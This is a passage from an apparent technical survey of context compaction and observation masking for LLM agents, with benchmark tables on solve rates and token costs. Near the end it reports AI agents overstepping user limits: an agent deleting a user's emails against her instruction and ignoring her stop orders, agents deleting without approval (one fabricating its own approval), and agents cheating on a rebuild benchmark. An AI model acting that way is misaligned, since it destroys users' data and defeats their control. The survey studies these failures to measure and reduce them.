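A threshold protects a session from overflowing the window whatever the model does. An agent that decides for itself when to compress still needs a threshold as a fallback because it may compress too late. As with MemGPT, one large tool output can exceed both the trigger and the window limit at once, so the protection depends on the margin between them. Codex's sample configuration limits each stored tool output to 12,000 tokens. With a window of 256,000 tokens, a prompt just under the cap of 230,400 would then grow to about 242,400 and still fit, though several large outputs at once could exceed the window. Mux can interrupt a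 response that runs more than five points past the threshold, and Docker Agent can compact and recover after an overflow.

The rule is also simple. It needs no training and no judgement from the model, it works the same way for every task, and a user can predict when it will trigger a summary. Its one parameter, the threshold, is easy to change, though accuracy in Chen and colleagues' tests didn't rise or fall consistently with it.

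A threshold also leaves the cached prompt intact until compression is triggered. Satish and colleagues tested the value of this by blanking old tool outputs either at a threshold or after every step. On 100 SWE-bench tasks with Qwen3.5-35B, the two versions solved similar shares, 53.7% with the threshold and 51.3% without it. But the threshold version cost 71% as much as an agent with no compression, while the every-step version cost 95% as much because it kept breaking the cache.

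## Observation masking: blanking old tool outputs

A program can also shrink the history without writing a summary. Observation masking replaces every tool output older than a set number of turns with a short placeholder, and keeps the agent's reasoning and actions in full. It targets tool outputs because they take up most of an agent's context. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) report that tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent.

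With a retention window of M turns, the program at turn t blanks the tool output of every turn i < t − M, so the agent always sees the last M outputs word for word. The table shows an invented bug fix at turn 5 with a window of two turns.

| Turn | Reasoning and action (kept) | Output before masking | Output after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Find where dates are parsed." Searches for parse_date | 41 matching lines | "Previous 41 lines omitted" |
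| 2 | "Probably utils/dates.py." Opens the file | 212 lines of code | "Previous 212 lines omitted" |
| 3 | "Line 88 drops the time zone." Runs the tests | 530 lines, one failure | Unchanged |
| 4 | "The failure fits. Check what the test expects." Opens the test | 60 lines of code | Unchanged |

The agent still knows which line is wrong and why, but it has to open the file again before it can edit that line.

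In the 100-call example, suppose tool outputs are 84% of the 2,000 tokens each call adds. With a window of ten, the last prompt is about 58,000 tokens instead of 208,000. The run uses 4.2 million input tokens, compared with 6.3 million under compaction and 10.9 million with no compression. Masking slows the growth of the history but doesn't limit it, because the reasoning and actions still add 320 tokens per call. The context would reach the 110,000-token threshold at call 261.

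### The Complexity Trap

Lindenbauer and colleagues ran SWE-agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for up to 250 turns per task. They compared an agent that kept its whole history with one that masked outputs older than the latest ten turns and one that summarised. The summariser condensed 21 turns at a time and left the latest ten untouched, so it first ran after 31 turns. They chose the ten-turn masking window in a pilot on 150 tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, where a window of 20 did worse.

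The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and the average cost per task in dollars.

| Model | Solved, full history | Solved, masking | Solved, summaries | Cost, full history | Cost, masking | Cost, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 1.12 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0 | 24.6 | 24.8 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 | 54.8 | 53.8 | 1.29 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
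| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.0 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4 | 36.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Masking halved the cost in four of the five settings. The exception, Qwen3-32B with thinking, had a median run of only 15 turns, which left little to mask and usually nothing to summarise.

In the first four rows, neither method changed the solve rate by more than chance could explain. For example, masking raised Qwen3-Coder's solve rate by 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 4.4. But for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, masking lowered the solve rate by 4 points (interval 0.2 to 7.8) and summaries lowered it by 9 (interval 5.2 to 13.0). JetBrains Research's *Cutting Through the Noise* (2025), a blog post about the same experiments, presents the savings as coming with no loss in solved tasks, which isn't true for that model.

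Masking seems to have done about as well as summarising in four settings and better in the fifth. The tests used 2025 models and a single summary prompt, adapted from the coding agent OpenHands. TRACE showed that a better summary prompt can recover a good part of what compaction loses.

### Why a crude rule keeps up

Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that the most recent context is often enough for a coding agent. Masking also keeps the agent's reasoning, which usually includes what it learned from each tool output, such as "line 88 drops the time zone". These notes are in effect summaries, written with the task in view as the agent read each output.

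Masking also starts saving after ten turns, while summarization starts after 31, and it makes no extra model calls. The summary calls made up as much as 7.2% of the cost per task, partly because each one processes a new stretch of history and can reuse almost nothing from the cache.

Summaries also tended to make runs longer. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average run took 52 turns with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with the full history. Qwen3-Coder's runs were 15% longer with summaries than with the full history. The researchers suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise make the agent stop. This fits the AppWorld finding that agents working from a summary were slower to recognise that a task was finished. With Qwen3-32B, however, masking rather than summaries lengthened runs, by 13%.

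Lindenbauer and colleagues tested whether a summariser might hide less failure if it were told to criticise the agent's progress, much as Reflexion does between attempts. On 150 tasks, the added criticism didn't improve the solve rate and made runs even longer, perhaps because each criticism gave the agent something else to try.

*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found a larger effect in agents that analyse data, where compaction multiplied the number of calls per run by 1.7 to 3.1. Among the agents that tended to stop early, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23%.

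### The bill under prompt caching

A sliding window works poorly with prompt caching. Each new turn pushes one more output out of the window, and blanking it changes the prompt ten turns back. In the 100-call example, this means about 20,000 tokens can't be read from the cache on nearly every call. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the input bill is equivalent to 2.05 million fresh tokens, compared with 1.28 million without compression. If they cost a fortieth, masking costs almost four times as much as no compression. Masking saves money in this example only if a cached token costs more than about a fifth as much as a fresh one.

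Two things may explain why masking still halved the cost. For Qwen3-32B, the price list that Lindenbauer and colleagues used had no discount for cached tokens, as they point out. For the other models, a few very long runs probably account for much of the saving, because the cost of a full history grows with the square of the run's length. A few expensive runs would also explain why the cost estimates have much wider intervals for the full history than for masking.

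Real token counts from a later study fall between these two cases. Zou, Wang and Hao (2026), in *Compress What You See, Not What You Say*, tested masking with a window of three on SWE-bench Verified. An agent built on Qwen3-4B read 1.22 million input tokens per task with masking and 1.65 million without, even though masking raised the number of calls from 37.9 to 60.6. But masking also raised the uncached share of the input from 3.1% to 8.5%. If cached tokens are priced at a tenth of the uncached rate, the two input bills are practically equal. At a fortieth, masking would cost about 44% more.

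The remedy is to blank outputs in batches, as Satish and colleagues did with their token threshold. This brings back a trigger unrelated to what the agent is doing, but it does less damage because the agent keeps its own reasoning.

Lindenbauer and colleagues also combined the two methods, masking from the start and summarising only after 43 turns had built up. On 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder, this cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone. When they summarised every 21 turns instead, the combination cost more than either method alone, because each kept breaking the cache that the other relied on. Unlike masking alone, the hybrid limits context length.

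### Search agents: where masking stops helping

Masking suits coding agents because their tool outputs are long and they can reopen files. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) tested the rule on agents that answer hard questions by searching. The study used nine open-weight models with 4 to 284 billion parameters and a window of five turns. Its main benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, has 830 questions and a fixed collection of documents, which let the researchers vary the quality of the search tool. They used BM25 (the keyword formula that beat Letta earlier), a general search model called Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and AgentIR, which its developers trained for search agents.

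Unlike the plain rule, their program records the tool's name and arguments in the placeholder and never blanks error messages. Blanking error messages too raised the smallest model's failure rate for opening pages from 18.6% to 22.6%. The program also stores every page the agent has fetched, so the agent can reopen a blanked page without searching for it again.

The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the combinations.

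| Search tool | Model | Without masking | With masking | Extra tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Qwen3.5-9B | 28.9 | 35.5 | 32.7 |
| BM25 | Qwen3.6-35B | 45.5 | 48.2 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Qwen3.6-35B | 55.9 | 66.3 | 35.5 |
| AgentIR | Qwen3.6-35B | 72.5 | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| AgentIR | Qwen3.5-35B | 62.9 | 74.6 | 53.5 |
| AgentIR | GPT-OSS-120B | 79.4 | 79.5 | 68.7 |
| AgentIR | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.5 | 84.3 | 57.7 |
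| AgentIR | Tongyi-DeepResearch | 80.7 | 79.6 | 48.3 |

Zhang and colleagues describe an inverted U in the gain from masking. With a weak search tool, the right documents rarely turn up, so clearing away the others adds only a few points. The gain is largest, up to 11.7 points, when a good search tool finds the evidence but the model can't yet pick it out. Once a model scores above about 70% without masking, it can filter the results itself and the gain mostly disappears. The three rows for Qwen3.6-35B show the whole curve, with gains of 2.7, 10.4 and 3.7 points as the search tool improves.

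The evidence that masking stops helping is better than the evidence that it hurts. Tongyi-DeepResearch answered nine fewer questions correctly out of 830 with masking. The largest loss was GPT-OSS-120B's 4.8 points on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, or five questions out of 103. The same model gained 8 points on another benchmark of 100 questions, where it scored 70.0% without masking, compared with 72.8% on GAIA. Zhang and colleagues put these two results in different regimes, but with so few questions the contrast could easily be noise. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost the highest score without masking, and masking still removed about a fifth of its errors.

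They describe masking as trading tokens for turns. It removes pages that the agent has mostly stopped using, and the agent uses the freed space to search more. On BrowseComp-Plus, every model made 20 to 92 more tool calls per question with masking. For Qwen3.5-35B, masking corrected about three wrong answers for each right answer it made wrong, while for GPT-OSS-120B the two counts were about equal. The corrected questions used fewer input tokens overall than they did without masking. The questions it made wrong used more, because the agent had to search again for evidence it had already seen.

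In Xia and colleagues' study of search agents, much of the benefit of summaries came from agents persisting longer, and the same may be true of masking. In one example, an agent with its full history settled on the wrong band after 24 turns. With masking, it kept looking for 36 turns and found the right one.

To show that agents make little use of old pages, Zhang and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token when it produces the next one. In three of the Qwen models, tool outputs received 25.6% of the attention and the agent's own reasoning 53.7%, although outputs made up over 85% of the text. The latest output received about 10%, the one before it 1.7%, and older ones about 0.7% each. The agents also rarely reopened pages from the middle of a run. These results support masking old outputs, but the researchers measured attention only at the first token of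 each reasoning step, so the figures leave out later lookups, such as checking a date halfway through the reasoning.

### What decides whether masking hurts

Masking does least harm when the agent can fetch the blanked output again, as it can with a file in a repository. If the agent has edited the file since reading it, rereading it is better than relying on the old output. Lindenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed window may still show a file's old contents after an edit.

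Running a tool again may not reproduce its earlier output. If a test fails once in twenty runs, the log of that failure may be the only evidence of the bug, and the test will probably pass if the agent runs it again. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (Franke, 2026) stores the exact original of each blanked output and lets the agent call it back, so the agent can still read the log of the failure. If the agent needs the current state of a web page or server that may have changed, it would have to run the tool again.

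Being able to fetch a blanked output again doesn't help if the agent doesn't try. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, GPT-OSS-120B had to find the month in which a singer's marriage ended. At turn 3 it read in a search result that the marriage had ended in June 2023 and that this was announced in August. The program later blanked that result. The agent then read an article about the announcement and answered August, whereas the same model without masking answered June.

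Zhang and colleagues blame the missing evidence, but the page was still in the store. The agent had also written the June date in its reasoning at turn 3, and masking keeps reasoning. It seems to have relied on the article it was reading rather than its earlier note.

The effect of masking also depends on the model's strength, though size and score without masking predict it poorly. Zou and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained further on coding tasks. With a window of three, masking lowered the original model's score from 14.5% to 12.2% and the further-trained model's score from 27.5% to 17.6%. Perhaps the further-trained model had learned to use its older outputs, so masking them hurt it more. But Qwen3-Coder 480B, a far stronger model, lost nothing with a window of ten. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Zou and colleagues tested the leading closed models, which are the most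 likely to make good use of a long history.

The size of the retention window may explain part of that difference. Zou and colleagues' own method keeps the latest outputs as text and turns older ones into compressed vectors that the model can still read. With Qwen3-4B, it solved 72 of 499 tasks when it kept the last eight outputs as text, 68 with three, 47 with one and 37 with none. Blanking removes more information than compressing, so a short window probably hurts a masking agent's results at least as much.

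The right window length also depends on the program around the model. When Lindenbauer and colleagues used their window of ten in OpenHands, performance dropped sharply, and it recovered with a window of 58. SWE-agent deletes failed retries from the history, but OpenHands keeps them, so after a run of failed calls the ten outputs an OpenHands agent still sees may all be error messages. The test covered only 50 tasks with one model, but it shows that a fixed window keeps the same number of turns whatever they contain.

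A small context window doesn't necessarily make masking worthwhile either. When Zou and colleagues stopped any Qwen3-4B run that passed 32,000 tokens, the agent solved 26 of 199 tasks with masking and 31 without compression, a gap that could be due to chance. It solved 42 with their compressed vectors, although those runs hit the limit more often than the masked ones.

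## A controlled comparison of fixed policies

In Lindenbauer and colleagues' experiments, masking began earlier in each run than summarising, so their results mix the effects of method and timing. In *Beyond Token Savings*, Satish and colleagues separated the two by varying what the program removes, when, and how much, while keeping the agent and the tasks the same. They tested 65 policies in nearly 35,000 runs.

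### The grid and the thresholds

The agent was mini-swe-agent, a bare loop with no context management of its own. It ran on three fairly small open-weight models: Qwen3.5-35B, Devstral-Small-2-24B and GLM-4.7-Flash. The tasks were 100 GitHub issues from SWE-bench Verified and 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench 1.0, a benchmark of command-line work such as building software and administering systems. The agent attempted each task three times under each policy.

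The comparison covers 65 policies. Five of the methods have an adjustable depth, and running each at three thresholds and three depths gives 45 policies. One of these methods deletes the oldest messages. The other four summarize either the whole history or only its older part, in free prose or under fixed headings. Six more methods mask old tool outputs, alone or combined with deletion or a summary, and add 18 policies. The remaining two are an agent with no compression and one that masks at every step. Only 13 of the 65 policies ran on all 140 tasks with all three models. The others ran with Qwen and Devstral on 25 SWE-bench tasks and 15 Terminal-Bench tasks.

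To set the thresholds, Satish and colleagues ran each model without compression and recorded the longest prompt in each run. They placed the thresholds near the 5th, 15th and 25th percentiles of those lengths, so most runs were long enough to trigger compression. They avoided thresholds close to the context window's limit because those would test only how agents cope with overflow. For Qwen, the thresholds were 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 tokens on SWE-bench and 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens on Terminal-Bench.

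### Results on SWE-bench

The table shows the main comparison, which uses the middle threshold and, where depth is adjustable, a depth of 0.5. "Solved" is the percentage of attempts that succeeded, and "bill" is the estimated input cost as a multiple of the uncompressed agent's.

| Policy | Qwen solved | Qwen bill | Devstral solved | Devstral bill | GLM solved | GLM bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
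| No compression | 53.0 | 1.00 | 55.7 | 1.00 | 41.0 | 1.00 |
| Delete the oldest messages | 44.3 | 0.87 | 55.7 | 0.89 | 38.3 | 0.78 |
| Mask at the threshold | 53.7 | 0.71 | 53.0 | 0.88 | 38.7 | 0.70 |
| Mask at every step | 51.3 | 0.95 | 38.7 | 0.91 | 41.3 | 0.78 |
| Summarise everything, free prose | 42.0 | 0.93 | 52.7 | 0.85 | 28.3 | 0.64 |
| Summarise everything, fixed headings | 43.0 | 0.85 | 47.3 | 0.99 | 29.0 | 0.65 |
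| Summarise the older part, fixed headings | 49.7 | 0.89 | 56.0 | 0.88 | 37.0 | 0.87 |
| Mask, then summarise under fixed headings | 50.7 | 0.83 | 57.0 | 0.89 | 38.7 | 0.77 |

With masking at the threshold, Qwen matched its solve rate with the full history while reading 57% as many tokens and taking 79% as long. When everything was summarised in free prose, it read 59% as many tokens, but its solve rate was 11 points lower than with the full history and it saved no time.

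The full summaries seem to have failed partly because they left the agent no recent text in its original form. Summarising only the older messages, under the same headings, raised the solve rate by 6.7 points with Qwen, 8.7 with Devstral and 8.0 with GLM, compared with summarising everything. Masking old outputs before summarising raised it by 7.7, 9.7 and 9.7 points. Chance would not easily explain any of the six gains, though neither change made a clear difference on Terminal-Bench.

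Masking and then summarising is also the policy in the study closest to what Claude Code does, and it came within 2.3 points of no compression for every model. Its results depend less on which model writes the summaries. On the 25-task subset, Qwen solved 53.3% when it wrote its own free-prose summaries of everything, 37.3% when the smaller Qwen3.5-9B wrote them and 28.0% when Gemma-4-12B did. With masking first, the figures were 68.0%, 62.7% and 66.7%.

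A policy that worked well for one model could work badly for another. Masking at every step lowered Qwen's score by 1.7 points and didn't lower GLM's, but it lowered Devstral's from 55.7% to 38.7%, and many of Devstral's runs hit the step limit. Deleting the oldest messages lowered Qwen's score by almost nine points and didn't lower Devstral's. Masking was therefore about 7 points better than deletion for Qwen and 17 points worse for Devstral. Satish and colleagues can't tell why the models responded differently. The models may differ in how well they recover lost information, but the thresholds also differed (21,000 tokens for Devstral, 15,000 for Qwen).

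### Why the bill falls by less than the token count

Satish and colleagues estimated costs by pricing a cached token at a tenth of a fresh one and the summariser's input at the full rate. Compression invalidates the cache, so policies that read about 60% as many tokens as the uncompressed agent cost 71% to 95% as much. The estimate omits output tokens, so it understates the cost of summaries.

Yang and colleagues separated the cost of broken caching from the cost of the agent's reaction to losing text. They ran mini-swe-agent on 201 SWE-bench Verified tasks and masked all but the latest ten outputs at every step. With cached tokens at a tenth of the fresh price, masking raised the cost of a run by 116% for Qwen3.6-27B and 87% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. With no cache discount, it lowered the cost by 19% and 25%. To isolate the effect of caching, they repriced the unmasked runs as if old outputs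 had been masked but the agent had acted the same way. For Qwen3.6-27B, broken caching alone accounted for 90 of the 116 percentage points. The rest came from changes in the agent's behaviour, such as reading files again.

This result is much worse than Satish and colleagues' estimate that masking at every step was slightly cheaper than no compression. One likely reason is that their program kept four outputs instead of ten, so less text had to be recomputed after each change to the prompt.

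Masking in batches avoids most of the cache cost, but the agent still behaves differently after masking. In SWE-agent, batched masking would have cut the cost of Qwen3.6-27B's runs by 14% to 22% if its actions had stayed the same. Instead, the runs grew by 23 to 28 steps, and a version that masked only when the break-even rule predicted a saving cost 9.6% more than no masking. None of the 33 combinations of method, model and agent program that Yang and colleagues tried was cheaper than leaving the history unchanged across the whole range of current API prices. GLM-4.7-Flash came closest because its runs averaged 171 steps, so each cut saved money on many later calls. With cached input at a tenth of the fresh price, its runs cost 13% less under the break-even rule than with no masking.

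With frontier models, too, using fewer tokens doesn't always lower the bill. In *You don't need long context*, compacting at 12,000 tokens cut GPT-5.6 Sol's input on SWE-bench Verified from 117 million tokens to 66 million, but the bill at list prices rose from $168 to $203. Most of the increase came from output, which grew from 3.1 to 5.3 million tokens at 50 times the price of a cached token. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose uncompressed runs were about twice as long, the same setting cut the bill from $420 to $313. The paper's headline savings of 2.2 to 8.8 times on long tasks assume lower prices for short contexts, which providers don't currently offer.

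Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, checked actual bills for Claude Code. Their most aggressive compressor removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs, but the bill rose by 6.8%. Tool outputs made up only about 3% of the cost in these runs, which averaged 4.5 turns, so there was little to save. Longer runs would give a compressor more to remove, but they would also make any extra turn more expensive. Compression could also cause errors. In one case, the compressor replaced raw search results with a ranked summary, and a shell command then counted the summary's lines, giving the agent a wrong number with no error message.

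The server's caching settings can reverse a comparison. In *Think or Remember*, Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026) priced the same recorded runs of Qwen3-8B under different caching rules. Dropping the model's earlier reasoning from the prompt cost 1.74 times as much as keeping it when the server could reuse its computation for text the model had written, but only 0.34 times as much when the server reused nothing.

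### Why shorter prompts can take longer

On Terminal-Bench with Qwen, most policies cut the tokens the agent read to between 25% and 40% of the uncompressed total, but every policy made it take longer. Policies that cut tokens to about a third could take 20% to 80% longer. Eleven of the 12 policies also lowered the solve rate, by 5 to 13 points.

Compression itself took much of the time. Commands in this benchmark return long outputs, so the context refilled quickly. The method that deletes the oldest messages did so about nine times per run, compared with fewer than two on SWE-bench. In solved runs, the four methods that only summarise spent 28% to 46% of the time writing summaries. Some agents also needed more calls. The largest increase came from combining masking at every step with deletion at a threshold. Successful runs with this combination took 180% more calls than the uncompressed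 agent's, though this figure comes from only a few tasks. Satish and colleagues suspect that many terminal tasks also depend on intermediate outputs and a record of earlier actions, which an agent can't recover by rereading code.

The comparison ran Qwen with prompt caching off, so the server reprocessed the entire prompt on every call. This slowed the uncompressed agent the most because it had the longest prompts. With caching on, its speed advantage would probably have been even larger.

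### Raising the threshold and cutting deeper

When Satish and colleagues raised Qwen's threshold on SWE-bench from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, at a depth of 0.5, average compactions per run fell from 4.85 to 1.15 and the resolve rate rose for every method. The rate rose from 50.7% to 62.7% with free-prose summaries of everything, and input cost fell from 1.10 to 0.92 times the uncompressed agent's. It rose from 50.7% to 73.3% with summaries of the older part under fixed headings. Devstral's resolve rate with fixed-heading summaries stayed between 72% and 73% at all three of its thresholds.

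This sweep had 75 runs across 25 tasks, so a rise of 12 points is nine runs. A higher threshold also leaves more runs uncompressed. When Qwen ran without compression, about 5% of its runs never reached 10,000 tokens, and about 28% never reached 20,000. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from compressing fewer runs, not from compressing at a better moment.

The effect of depth depended on the method. At 15,000 tokens, increasing the depth from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the resolve rate from 61.3% to 50.7% when the program deleted the oldest messages, as one would expect when more of the history is lost. With free-prose summaries of everything, the same increase raised the rate from 50.7% to 60.0%.

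Depth may not explain the result for summaries. Satish and colleagues capped each summary at 4,096 tokens, so at this threshold, summarizing the whole history removed roughly 70% or more of it, even when the nominal depth was 0.3. The settings differed mainly in the summary length the prompt requested. Requesting a long summary may have produced padding, or the difference of seven runs may be noise.

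A higher threshold isn't better when it leaves too little room for the next turn. VG and PS (2026) tested their own company's compaction system in *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*, using Qwen3.8-27B with a window of about 56,000 tokens. They took 25 SWE-bench tasks that had run long and tried each twice at each setting. The agent solved 21 of 50 attempts with a threshold of 24,000 tokens, 19 with 32,000, 16 with 48,000 and 18 with no compaction. These differences could easily be chance, but the mechanism is plausible because most of the failures came from a single stretch of reasoning that used up the rest of the window, usually before the history reached 48,000 tokens.

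In the main experiment, on 100 tasks with a slightly smaller window, compaction at about 22,000 tokens raised the resolve rate on long sessions from 41% to 53%. The gain disappeared in a test on 60 of those tasks with a limit of 45 minutes per session. The median summary took 161 seconds to write, and more of the compacted sessions ran out of time.

### Similar scores, different tasks

Two policies can solve about the same number of tasks without solving the same ones. Satish and colleagues counted a SWE-bench task as solved if at least two of its three attempts succeeded. By that measure, Qwen solved 53 of the 100 tasks without compression. Each compression policy solved between 2 and 7 of the other 47, and lost between 6 and 14 of the original 53. Masking followed by a free-prose summary solved 52 tasks, gaining 7 and losing 8. Deleting the oldest messages gained 3 and lost 14.

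Some of this turnover would happen without any change of policy. In the AppWorld experiments on summary prompts, two uncompressed runs of the same agent disagreed on about 17% of tasks. A majority of three attempts varies less than a single run, but a swap of seven tasks for eight could still be mostly luck. A swap of three tasks for 14 is much harder to explain by luck.

Satish and colleagues conclude that the best policy varies by task and that developers should adapt the policy to the task. To do that, a program would have to predict which policy suits a task before starting it. The variation across tasks doesn't show that anyone can make that prediction.

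### Larger models and higher thresholds

The low thresholds are the main reason to be careful with these results. Qwen's middle threshold of 15,000 tokens is about 15% of the window the researchers gave it, and less than a sixtieth of Claude Code's default threshold for a million-token window. A deployed coding agent would finish many of these tasks without compacting its context.

Tests at other thresholds suggest that the penalty grows quickly as the threshold gets low. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used a rule that keeps a short record of each old tool call and drops long outputs. When the rule runs again, it discards what it kept the last time. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2.6 solved 73.9% of tasks with its full context, 73.3% with a limit of 32,000 tokens, 71.9% with 16,000 and 67.6% with 8,000. GLM-4.7-Flash, which Satish and colleagues also tested, solved 43.2%,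 43.6%, 41.2% and 30.7% at the same settings. Qwen's thresholds of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens are roughly where the losses begin, which may be why small changes mattered so much.

With stronger models, even very low thresholds can be harmless on coding tasks. In *You don't need long context*, compaction at 12,000 tokens changed the SWE-bench Verified score from 70.0% to 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 84.4% to 84.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By contrast, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* found that GPT-5.6 Luna passed less often and took more steps on AppWorld as the compression window shrank.

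Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested thresholds closer to those in use, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, on tasks that take hours. The threshold made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning papers, GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 with a threshold of 160,000 and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above. But each score comes from two runs on each of three papers, so only large effects would show up.

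The differences between models that Satish and colleagues found also appear at this level. When the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries on PaperBench, Opus 4.6 scored about the same as before, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell by more than half, to 0.18. Removing the agent's earlier reasoning before summarising lowered GPT-5.4's score just as much but did not lower the other two models' scores. None of the alternatives Salle and colleagues tried, including masking, clearly beat having the agent summarise its own history.

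These experiments only partly address the complaint that fixed rules compress at the wrong moment. Every compression policy in *Beyond Token Savings* runs at a token count, at every step or both, and none lets the agent choose when to compress. Raising the threshold makes compression later and rarer, but no more likely to fall between two subtasks. A direct test would keep the method, depth and number of compactions the same and change only whether they happen at the end of a subtask or in the middle of one.

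## User instructions lost in compaction

A solve rate measures how many tasks an agent finishes, not whether it followed the user's conditions along the way, such as asking before it deletes anything. If compaction drops one of these conditions, the score may not change, because the agent still knows what to do next.

### A deleted inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described on X how an agent had deleted her email (quoted in Willison, 2026). She was running the open-source agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and Yue says the agent lost the instruction during that step. Her screenshot shows commands to trash everything older than 15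 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. She told the agent three times within three minutes to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer.

Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports the loss of the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds of deleted emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempted deletion. Yue herself attributed the failure to compaction, but this does not explain why the agent also ignored the orders to stop that she sent after the compaction.

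*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) cites similar reports from other users, whose coding agents stopped following standing instructions after a compaction or carried out plans still awaiting approval.

### The inbox experiment

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. Their agent ran on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and could list, read and delete emails in an inbox of 460 messages, about 157,000 tokens. The user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until told to. This instruction was the only safeguard, because the program did not block deletions. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it with OpenClaw's summary prompt, then sent a message such as "Keep going" that did not authorise any deletion.

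The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the user's instruction. In one of these sessions, the summary described the request as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten.

The 100 sessions come from only 20 compacted runs, each continued with five different phrases, so the percentages are less precise than they look. The instruction survived in 25 sessions, or five of the 20 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%). Losing the instruction made a violation much more likely, but the agent still deleted no emails in most of the sessions without it.

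Wang and colleagues also repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, which cut the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. The summary was unchanged, so where it described the task as deletion, it conflicted with the repeated instruction.

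This design can't separate the effect of compaction from the effect of being further through the inbox, where deleting is a more natural next step, because no agent got that far with its full history. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by making the same forbidden request with and without compaction. Seven models received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that broke it. With the rule still in the context, none of them complied with the request. After compaction, they complied in 30% of cases, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In a sample of 81 compacted cases, the models broke the rule in none of the cases where the summary had kept it and in 40% of those where it hadn't.

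Chen's summaries were very short, which makes these rates high. Loosening the limit from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%.

### Why a summary drops them

Wang and colleagues call an instruction like Yue's a side constraint, meaning a user's requirement or preference about how the agent carries out a task. It stays in force until the user changes it or its scope ends. Removing it leaves the goal intact but changes which ways of reaching the goal are acceptable. For example, a user might ask the agent to email Sarah that they will be late, and to show them every draft before sending from now on. Telling Sarah is the goal, and showing drafts is the side constraint, which also applies to later emails.

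This definition explains much of the loss. Standard prompts instruct the model to summarize whatever the agent needs to continue, and an agent can continue without a side constraint. Salle and colleagues suggest the same explanation, and add that an agent can recover most other lost information by rereading its files.

In Salle and colleagues' experiments, summaries dropped user constraints even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. One of their benchmarks has the agent rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no deriving the new code from the old. The first summary in a run was missing 0.9 of the three rules on average, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. Each summary draws on the one before it, so a lost rule rarely comes back. Losses varied widely by model, with an average of 0.5 rules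 missing per summary for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Some agents broke the rules on this benchmark, but they began cheating before the first compaction, so losing a rule in compaction can't have started it. Cheating might even cause the loss, since an agent that is already cheating has little reason to restate the rule in its summary.

Arbitrary rules are most at risk. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 points, but raised violations of safety norms that models tend to respect anyway, such as not wiping a production database, by only 6. Violations did not rise when a rule was in the system message, which the program preserved, but rose 50 points when the user gave the same rule. Inspect carries the user's original input over unchanged, so only conditions that come up later are at risk.

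### The CONPACT tests

To measure the loss more widely, Wang and colleagues built a test suite called CONPACT. They wrote 15 side constraints, such as "Reply in bullet points only, no paragraphs" and a ban on opening a confidential folder. In each of three settings (chat, tool use and research), they inserted each constraint into the first user message of 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens, which gives 750 cases per compactor. The chat histories join an average of 128 conversations, the tool-use histories join about seven agent runs, and each research history is a single long run. A judge model, GPT-5.4, decided whether the compacted text still stated the constraint. Its labels matched a human annotator's on all 50 cases that both labelled.

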